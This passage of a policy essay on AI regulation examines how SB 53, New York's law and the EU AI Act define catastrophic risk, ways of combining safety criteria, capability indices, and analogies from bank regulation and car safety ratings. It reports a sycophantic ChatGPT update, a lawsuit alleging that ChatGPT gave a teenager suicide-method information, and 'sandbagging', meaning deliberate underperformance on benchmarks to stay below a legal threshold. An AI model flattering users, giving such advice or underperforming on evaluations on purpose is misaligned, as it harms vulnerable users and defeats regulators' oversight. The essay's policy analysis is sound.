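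OpenAI published them along with an update meant to improve ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 mental health experts contributed, and that unsatisfactory answers fell by 65 to 80 per cent. The size of the improvement depends on the measure. When experts compared the new model with GPT-4o, unsatisfactory answers fell by 39 to 52 per cent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of answers that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 27 to 92 per cent on test prompts about psychosis, and from 77 to 91 per cent on prompts about suicide.

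Multiplying the remaining 9 per cent failure rate by 750,000 people would not show how many receive a bad answer, because OpenAI built these tests from cases that its existing models handled badly. It warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The safeguards do sometimes fail, however. OpenAI has acknowledged that they need to become more reliable in long conversations, and that its filters have let harmful content through because they rated it as less serious than it was.

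Whether a chatbot caused a particular death is a separate, disputed question. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In an earlier case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, but a settlement does not establish what caused the death.

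Even if the allegations are true, these deaths would fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk. If a flaw in a chatbot led to one additional death per 10,000 people in a group of 750,000, 75 people would die. That is more than the threshold in the three state laws, but each death would be a separate incident. The deaths would also be too few to stand out in national suicide statistics. An improvement that prevented one death per 10,000 people in the same group would save 75 lives and be just as hard to detect.

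A prosecutor might argue that a single faulty update is a single incident, however many conversations it affects. SB 53's list of conduct would still be an obstacle because it does not include encouraging someone to commit suicide, which is a separate crime from murder in California.

### Reasons to keep the definition narrow

It is reasonable to require special precautions against harms that are both enormous and irreversible, because a regulator cannot wait for the first case and then improve the rules. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic model within days of noticing the problem, but nobody can withdraw an engineered virus once it has spread. Smaller harms can also be irreversible for the people who suffer them, but society can learn from early cases and prevent later ones.

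A narrow definition is also easier to enforce. In New York, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A company facing such fines should be able to tell what the law requires. It can test whether a model helps novices make known biological weapons. It would have more trouble showing that it had managed every risk to "society as a whole", and an official would find it harder to prove a violation.

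Regulators also have limited time. The chairs of the EU drafting group thought the AI Office had too little capacity even to follow developments in frontier AI, and wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people. A much longer list of risks would leave those officials less time for each one.

Finally, a frontier law does not have to cover every risk, because other laws cover some of them. The Center for Data Innovation argues that discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data belong in rules on how people use AI systems, such as Colorado's SB26-189 on automated decisions, Illinois's amendments to its Human Rights Act and California's rules on automated decision-making. California also regulates companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires their operators to have a procedure for preventing harmful content about suicide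 and for referring users in danger to crisis services. New York's frontier law also states that its duties add to those in other laws.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for later policies, and write that it "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". But the evidence will mostly concern catastrophic risk, because that is what developers have to assess. It will be much less useful to legislators deciding whether to cover other harms.

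### Gaps between the laws

Several laws can divide the work only if each important harm falls under at least one of them. Harm from a general-purpose chatbot is difficult to assign. SB 243 covers chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs, but excludes some built for purposes such as customer service or productivity. People use ChatGPT both to write software and to discuss their marriages, so lawyers can argue over whether SB 243 covers it. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI said that advice on deeply personal matters had not been a primary focus, and that people's use of ChatGPT for such advice had grown much more common over the previous year.

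SB 243 also applies at a different stage from the frontier laws. Its main requirements concern what an operator does when a user talks about suicide. It does not require the developer to test an update for sycophancy before releasing it, and flattery can do harm in conversations where suicide never comes up.

Rules on the use of AI can also place a duty on the wrong company. An employer can check whether an automated hiring system discriminates, but a firm that builds a product on someone else's model has little control over behavior the model learned in training. The company best able to prevent the harm may then have little reason to do so, as in Laufer and colleagues' model of developers and adapters.

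These gaps are a good argument for better chatbot laws, but a weaker one for redefining catastrophe. If California added mental distress to SB 53, the duty would apply only to models above the law's compute threshold, although smaller models can flatter and mislead users just as well. A law covering every widely used chatbot, whatever its size, would fit the problem better. ZwillGen (2025) reports that several states were already considering bills on companion chatbots and on AI in mental health treatment.

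### Evidence on whether one duty crowds out another

More worryingly, a law on catastrophes could make other problems worse. The multitask model predicts this if a company has to meet its new duties from a fixed safety budget.

To find out whether this happens, researchers would need to know how much staff time and computing power companies devoted to each type of risk before and after the laws took effect. They could then compare companies covered by the laws with similar companies that are not, as Propper and colleagues compared English hospitals with Scottish ones. If work on unregulated risks fell only at the covered companies, that would be good evidence of crowding out. Independent tests could show whether those companies' models also became more sycophantic or more biased than their competitors'. But few companies are large enough to be covered, and they differ greatly from the rest,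 so even a careful comparison would leave much uncertainty.

Illinois's independent audits, which begin in 2028, could supply some of the data. Auditors must examine a developer's internal controls and check whether it has complied with its duties on catastrophic risk. The act does not require them to record what the developer spends on other risks, so they would have to collect that information separately.

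The public evidence so far is indirect and comes mostly from OpenAI. After the sycophancy episode, the company admitted that its process for reviewing general behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its process for the safety risks it tracked. This fits the theory that tracked risks get more attention, but it does not show that tracking them took attention away from anything else. The review of general behaviour might have been just as informal if OpenAI had tracked no risks. The removal of persuasion is a clearer case of a narrow definition excluding a risk from a company's strictest tests. But both events happened months before California passed SB 53, so they are evidence of how OpenAI set its own priorities rather than how it responded to a law.

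Later events suggest that a company can expand its work on a risk SB 53 doesn't list when it has other reasons to care about that risk. OpenAI published its work with the 170 experts less than a month after SB 53 became law, and heise online's *ChatGPT* reports that the company planned to include such conversations in its safety tests for future models. SB 53 required none of this. The work must have begun before the law passed, and OpenAI was also facing lawsuits and bad publicity, so the timing doesn't show what effect the law had.

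The risk of crowding out is therefore probably greatest for harms that nobody sues over and journalists rarely notice. A family can sue over a death, and users can post screenshots of absurd flattery within hours. But people may never notice, and so never report, that a chatbot has gradually made them more isolated or more confident in a false belief.

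## Using several criteria instead of one

If a metric leaves out something important, regulators can add another that covers it. China's refusal tests, for example, set both a minimum refusal rate for forbidden questions and a maximum for acceptable ones. But regulators who measure the same things can still reach opposite verdicts on the same product if they combine the results differently.

### Four ways to combine scores

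Suppose a regulator must decide which of three AI systems may go on sale. It scores each system from 0 to 100 on four aspects of safety, with higher scores meaning greater safety.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to misuse | 65 | 30 | 55 |
| Security | 65 | 95 | 85 |
| Reliability | 65 | 95 | 85 |
| Privacy | 65 | 95 | 85 |
| Average | 65 | 78.75 | 77.5 |

System A is mediocre at everything. System B is excellent except that it readily helps people do harm, and System C has a milder form of the same weakness.

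The regulator could set a floor of 60 for every score. A would pass, while B and C would fail on misuse. Or the regulator could set an alarm that stops a system if any score falls below, say, 40. Both rules have the same logical form, since they depend only on a system's lowest score. But in practice, a floor is usually set at the level of an acceptable product and an alarm at the level of a dangerous one. C's lowest score is 55, so it fails the floor but does not set off the alarm.

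A weighted index adds the scores instead. If the weights are equal and the regulator requires an average of 70, B and C pass and A fails. The regulator would then approve the system that helps people do harm and reject A, the only one without a marked weakness.

Finally, the regulator could run one cheap test on every system and have experts examine those that score below a cut-off. Suppose the test measures reliability and the cut-off is 70. Only A goes to the experts, and B goes on sale without anyone checking how it handles dangerous requests. If the test had measured resistance to misuse, all three systems would have gone to the experts, who could have distinguished B's weakness from C's.

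| Rule | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of 60 on every score | Approved | Refused | Refused |
| Alarm below 40 on any score | Approved | Refused | Approved |
| Average of at least 70 | Refused | Approved | Approved |
| Reliability test, then experts below 70 | Experts decide | Approved | Approved |

The best rule for combining criteria depends on whether strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. Good privacy does not make a biological weapon less deadly, so resistance to misuse needs its own minimum score or alarm. An average works better for several tests of the same property, because their errors partly cancel. If four tests are equally noisy and their errors are independent, their average has half the typical error of a single test.

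Requiring a minimum score on every test makes a safe system more likely to fail by chance. If the tests are independent and a safe system has a 5 per cent chance of failing each one by chance, it has a 19 per cent chance of failing at least one of four and a 64 per cent chance of failing at least one of twenty. A regulator who keeps adding minimum scores will have to lower them or allow retests, and retests give unsafe systems more chances to pass by luck.

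The same choice arises when criteria determine what a law covers. If a law covers only products that meet every criterion, a company can escape by missing one. Nvidia escaped the 2022 American chip controls this way by reducing only its chips' data speed. A law that covers products meeting any one criterion is harder to escape, but it catches more harmless products.

### Value judgements and conflicting goals

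The weights in an index determine how much a high score on one kind of safety can make up for a low score on another. With equal weights, a company can offset a loss of ten points on misuse with a gain of ten on privacy. If the regulator raises the weight on misuse from 25 to 40 per cent and divides the rest equally among the other criteria, B's index falls from 78.75 to 69 and it fails, while C still passes with 73.

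Defenders of indexes can reply that floors involve value judgements too, since somebody has to decide that 60 is enough, and that published weights at least let critics see and dispute the judgement. That is a fair answer to the charge of concealment, but strong scores can still offset a dangerous one. Even a geometric mean, which penalises imbalance by multiplying the scores, would give B a score of 71. The simplest solution is to keep the index and add a separate floor for each danger that nothing else can offset.

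Floors can be impossible to meet together when goals conflict. Suppose a company can detect more misuse only by storing and reading more of its customers' conversations, so its scores for misuse detection and privacy cannot add up to more than 110. A floor of 60 on each would ban every system. Supporters of floors can answer that regulators should discover such conflicts and settle them openly, perhaps with floors of 60 and 50, instead of leaving companies to settle them in private. This answer is persuasive if the conflict is real, but companies have a motive to exaggerate it, so regulators need technical advice from outside those companies.

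### The EU's seven criteria

The EU's AI Act provides two ways to classify a model as posing systemic risk. Under the current text of *Article 51* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the act presumes for models above its compute threshold, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can make this decision on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

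For those decisions, the Commission must consider seven criteria, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* reproduces:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or related figures such as cost, time and energy
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
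- the model's reach in the EU market, which the act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users there have access
- the number of registered end users

The act gives these criteria no weights and calls for an "overall assessment". The first three overlap, because training compute depends mainly on the number of parameters and the amount of data. A small model distilled from a large one could score low on all three and still be very capable. Evaluation scores and user numbers add much more information, because they can be high even when the model is small.

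The number of users matters because a minor fault can do widespread harm when hundreds of millions of people use the same chatbot. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a study for the Commission that recommends reach as a key indicator. Reach alone is a poor guide to danger, though, because a model that helps people make weapons is dangerous even with one user, far fewer than the 10,000 business users a translation model could easily have.

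An overall assessment also gives officials discretion, which invites lobbying and makes it hard for companies to know in advance whether the law will cover them. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* contains some protection against endless lobbying, because a company can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation only after six months and must give new and detailed reasons. The best defence of discretion, however, is that companies also lobby over fixed formulas, as carmakers did over the assumed share of electric driving in plug-in hybrids.

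### California's advice on thresholds

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, commissioned expert advice in September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill. In response, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, distinguished four kinds of threshold:

| What the threshold measures | Example | When the figure becomes available |
|---|---|---|
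| The developer | Number of employees | At any time |
| The cost of the model | Training compute | Before training, as an estimate |
| The model itself | Score on a test of finding software flaws | After training |
| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | After release |

Under one proposal, lawmakers would start with the threshold closest to the law's purpose, then check when the figure becomes available, how easily people can agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can verify it. The timing matters because the most relevant measures become available last. For example, a regulator cannot use the number of users to decide whether a company must take care over its training data, because nobody will know that number until after release.

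Bommasani and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should not use compute alone, and that it works best as an easy first filter. They also caution against generic measures of company size. DeepSeek, a small Chinese developer, has produced very influential models, while a huge firm in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. Lawmakers should be able to replace a metric, not just update its threshold.

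California's SB 53, passed later that year, follows this advice only in part. Its basic duties depend on compute alone. Its strictest duties also depend on total company revenue, the kind of generic measure the advice was meant to discourage. The law does use compute mainly to decide who must assess and report risks, which is close to using it as a filter, but a developer below the threshold never reaches the next stage.

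### An index of capability

Several proposals would define frontier models by what they can do. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, write such a definition and update it regularly. A study for the Commission shows what one might look like. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, combine four public benchmarks:

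score = 2.60*K* + 3.27*S* + 2.30*M* + 1.98*P* − 5.25

*K* is the share of questions that a model answers correctly on a broad knowledge test. *S*, *M* and *P* are its shares on difficult science, hard mathematics and programming questions. The weights come from principal component analysis of more than 30 models, the method Ren and colleagues used to measure capability. The threshold is the score of a reference model, for example GPT-4o, which scores 0.99.

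A model with 70 per cent on knowledge, 50 on science, 55 on mathematics and 90 on programming would score 1.25, so the law would cover it. If its developer made it do nine points worse on science, the score would fall to 0.96 and the law would no longer cover it.

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest running the tests in stages to save money. A model that scored below 65 per cent on the knowledge test would need no further testing. This would spare small developers most of the work, but it would also make deliberate failure easier, because a score of 64 per cent on that one test would be enough to avoid the rest.

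They have three answers to such "sandbagging". A poor score on a well-known benchmark would put off customers, the rules would prohibit training on the test questions, and a regulator who got a better result with the same method could use that result instead. The first answer is persuasive for a model sold to the public, but much weaker for one that a company uses only internally, because customers never see its score.

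Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single number closely approximates models' results on 39 benchmarks, so combining benchmarks loses little information. But that number measures general ability, and none of the four tests in the proposed index measures whether a model has good safeguards or can help make a pathogen. A specialised biological model might fail all four. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) address this gap by recommending expensive safety tests for any model that either passes a capability threshold or is meant for a high-risk field.

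Public benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought leading models might already have reached the highest achievable score on the programming test by May 2025. They recommend revising the tests, thresholds and reference models every six months, far more often than legislatures usually amend statutes.

### Rules for companies instead of models

Another approach is to regulate the developer. In a 2025 Carnegie Endowment essay, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that a law could apply to companies that spend heavily on AI research and development. It would cover a company's experiments, internal models and security as well as the models it sells. Such a law would also have covered Anthropic in 2026, even if its individual models had needed little compute.

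The California group's warning about DeepSeek applies here too, because a small company can build a dangerous model. Measuring only AI spending avoids covering large firms in other industries unnecessarily, but it can still miss a small developer. A law could cover that developer by applying either to companies above a spending limit or to models that do well on tests of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's framework covers only developers that meet both its compute test and its size test, so it leaves out a small firm with a very dangerous model.

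Fixed costs are the best argument for accepting this gap. A $2 million audit takes 0.4 per cent of revenue from a company that earns $500 million, but 20 per cent from one that earns $10 million. The best reply is to vary the duties instead of exempting small firms. Hobbhahn and colleagues, for example, suggest avoiding benchmarks that cost more than about $1,000 to run. Any company able to train a large model could afford that amount, and only models with worrying results would then need an expensive review.

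### Outside evaluators and Amodei's outline

Experts can weigh evidence that does not fit into a formula, but a company that chooses and pays its own evaluator may choose a lenient one. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping". Its framework suggests that a government agency rate evaluators on the rigour of their published reasoning and randomly assign those with good ratings to developers. The evaluators would be paid from a common fund. They would see the unredacted risk report and could publish their disagreements with it.

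In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outside evaluation is one part of a broader outline for federal law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes its five elements:

- **Risk assessments.** A developer would assess each new frontier model when it starts training the model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
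- **Mandatory testing.** Government agencies or licensed organisations would test for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks. The government could block a release, or even training and internal use.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would have roughly the access that employees have to a company's safety practices.
- **A limit on self-improvement.** A much more capable model might have to wait before its developer could use it to improve later models.
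- **Pacing.** Legislation would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

A developer would have to satisfy every element, so a good risk assessment could not make up for a failed test. The first three elements do not depend on any single number, but the last two need a measure of capability, because somebody has to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable than the previous one. Pretraining loss alone would be a bad measure, for the reasons Kaplan gave when he proposed tracking other quantities alongside it.

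Critics doubt that an AI company should design these rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A market leader might favour rules it already meets. Anthropic, for example, already waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on future models. Amodei now argues for binding law because one company that defects can endanger everyone, and writes that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. This answers the objection to self-regulation but not the concern about who drafts the law. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports an unenthusiastic response outside the company.

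The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised an OpenAI policy blueprint for listing obligations without stating their prerequisites. Amodei's outline has the same practical problem, since mandatory testing requires reliable tests and qualified testers. Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist.

The power to block a model also gives officials a lot of discretion. Anthropic's framework offers several ways to limit that discretion. An agency could be allowed to act only on listed violations, such as an evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe, and could be required to persuade a court before imposing a penalty. These limits would make favouritism harder. They would also slow the agency down, although the framework allows temporary measures when a catastrophe is imminent.

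### Banks and the leverage ratio

Bank regulators have already added simpler measures to one that companies had learned to exploit. A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that losses fall on shareholders before depositors. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets international minimums. Its main measure gives safe assets a low weight and risky ones a high weight:

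capital ratio = capital / (*w*₁*A*₁ + *w*₂*A*₂ + …)

Each *A* is the value of one kind of asset and each *w* is its risk weight. From 2007, the Basel II rules let large banks estimate the risks with their own models, subject to supervisors' approval. A lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) studied German banks that adopted model-based regulation at different times. The banks' models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Loans made under the models had lower risk weights but defaulted more often. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the extra risk.

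The next set of rules, Basel III, added a leverage ratio, which requires a bank's capital to be at least 3 per cent of its total exposures, without risk weights. In 2017 the committee added an output floor, which prevents a bank's risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5 per cent of the figure a standard formula gives.

Suppose a bank has assets of €1,000 billion and capital of €25 billion. Its own models give an average risk weight of 20 per cent, so its weighted assets are €200 billion and its capital ratio is 12.5 per cent, above the basic minimum of 8 per cent. But its leverage ratio is only 2.5 per cent, which is below the minimum for that measure. If the standard formula gives an average weight of 45 per cent, the output floor raises its weighted assets to about €326 billion. This lowers its capital ratio to 7.7 per cent, which is also below the minimum.

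A leverage ratio on its own would encourage banks to take risks, because it requires as much capital for a government bond as for a speculative loan. Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang found in *The Leverage Ratio, Risk-Taking and Bank Stability* (2017) that European banks with low leverage ratios took somewhat more risk in response to the new rule, but the benefit of their additional capital outweighed the added risk. Choi, Holcomb and Morgan likewise found in *Bank Leverage Limits and Regulatory Arbitrage* (2020) that large American banks moved into riskier securities without becoming riskier overall.

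Banks have gamed the leverage ratio too. Some cut their short-term lending just before the reporting date and expand it again afterwards, a practice the Basel Committee condemned in 2018. The output floor is too recent for good evidence, since the EU began phasing it in only in 2025. Still, the leverage ratio shows that a crude second measure can help if its errors differ from those of the first. An AI regulator would therefore gain more by pairing compute with tests of dangerous capabilities than by pairing it with parameter count.

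### Minimum scores in car safety ratings

Euro NCAP, a European consumer programme, has published crash-test ratings since 1997. According to RAC's *What is Euro NCAP?*, the Rover 100 met the legal standards of the time but earned one star in the programme's early tests, and Rover stopped making it a year later as sales collapsed. Some carmakers had called four stars impossible, but a Volvo earned them five months after Rover's result.

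For many years Euro NCAP has scored cars in separate areas, such as protection of adults, children and pedestrians, and technology that helps avoid crashes. A car must reach a minimum in every area to earn a given number of stars. In 2017 the Fiat Punto scored 51 per cent for protecting adults but zero for safety technology, and received no stars. The same basic design had earned five in 2005, before the programme made its tests harder. Auto Express describes later changes, including a 2020 test of the danger a heavy car poses to people in a smaller one, and a 2023 requirement to detect children left inside.

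Data from real crashes mostly support the ratings. Lie and Tingvall (2002) found that in collisions between cars, those with three or four stars were about 30 per cent safer for severe and fatal injuries than those with two stars or no rating. They found no significant difference for minor injuries, and warned that the ratings might predict less well for individual models. A later Swedish analysis of police reports on about 200,000 two-car crashes found that five-star cars had a 22 per cent lower risk of serious or fatal injury than two-star cars, and a 40 per cent (±16 points) lower risk of death.

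A smaller British analysis of 1,259 people in frontal crashes found no significant link between ratings and deaths or severe injuries, but its margins of error were so wide that it does little to contradict the Swedish figures. In one comparison, the odds of a severe head injury in a worse-rated car could have been anywhere from a fifth to 1.7 times those in the best-rated cars.

The Swedish evidence shows that the ratings identify safer cars, but it does not show how much the ratings caused cars to improve. Laws and technology were also changing, and five stars meant something different in 2005 than in 2018. The evidence also does not show whether minimum scores work better than an average would. It does show that a rating can remain informative for decades when its publisher keeps changing the tests. Researchers can check Euro NCAP's scores against a large number of real accidents, but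 AI regulators lack such data.

### Keeping the criteria up to date

One way for lawmakers to deal with proxies that become less reliable over time is a purpose clause, which explains what the law is for and may tell courts to interpret every other provision in light of that purpose. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends such clauses for AI laws. It notes that they have influenced important court decisions, but that there is little empirical evidence on whether they work.

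A purpose clause is most likely to help when a word is ambiguous. If a law covers "training" without defining it, a court could use the clause to decide whether generating synthetic data counts. The clause is much less useful with a number, because a judge can hardly read 10²⁶ as 10²⁵ to serve the law's purpose. A purpose clause is easy to include, but it cannot replace amending the law.

According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, American agencies often treat scheduled reviews as a formality, while reviews in other countries often work well. A review is more likely to matter if the reviewer must compare the metric with outcomes and can change the metric. California's annual review of its frontier law meets only part of this standard, because the legislature must approve any change.

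Rules can be very slow to amend. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned countries from placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, so it did not violate the treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on a better definition until 1979.

American agencies normally have to invite public comment on a new rule, then wait 30 days after publishing it before it takes effect. They can sometimes issue an interim rule first and take comments later. The Commerce Department's rule against Nvidia's modified chips took effect in less than a week this way. This faster process gives companies less warning, and officials may overlook a mistake that public comments would have revealed. An interim rule that expires unless the agency confirms it after hearing comments would limit the damage.

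Incident reports can show whether a proxy still tracks harm. Their main advantage over tests is that they can reveal harms nobody thought to test for. Bommasani and colleagues recommend requiring developers to report certain events and letting users report others voluntarily. They would start with a narrow list of harms, because too many trivial reports can hide the important ones, and widen it as evidence accumulates. But even mandatory systems in other fields miss many events, and companies have a reason not to report them. Some systems therefore offer confidentiality, as NASA does for people who report aviation safety problems.

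To check a threshold, a regulator needs incident reports for models on both sides of it and some measure of how much those models are used. Suppose that models below a compute threshold account for 80 per cent of incidents and 95 per cent of use. Models above the threshold then cause nearly five times as many incidents for the same amount of use, although the share of incidents alone could make the threshold look useless. If the models below it accounted for only 80 per cent of use, the rate would be the same on both sides, and the regulator would have good reason to look for a different metric.
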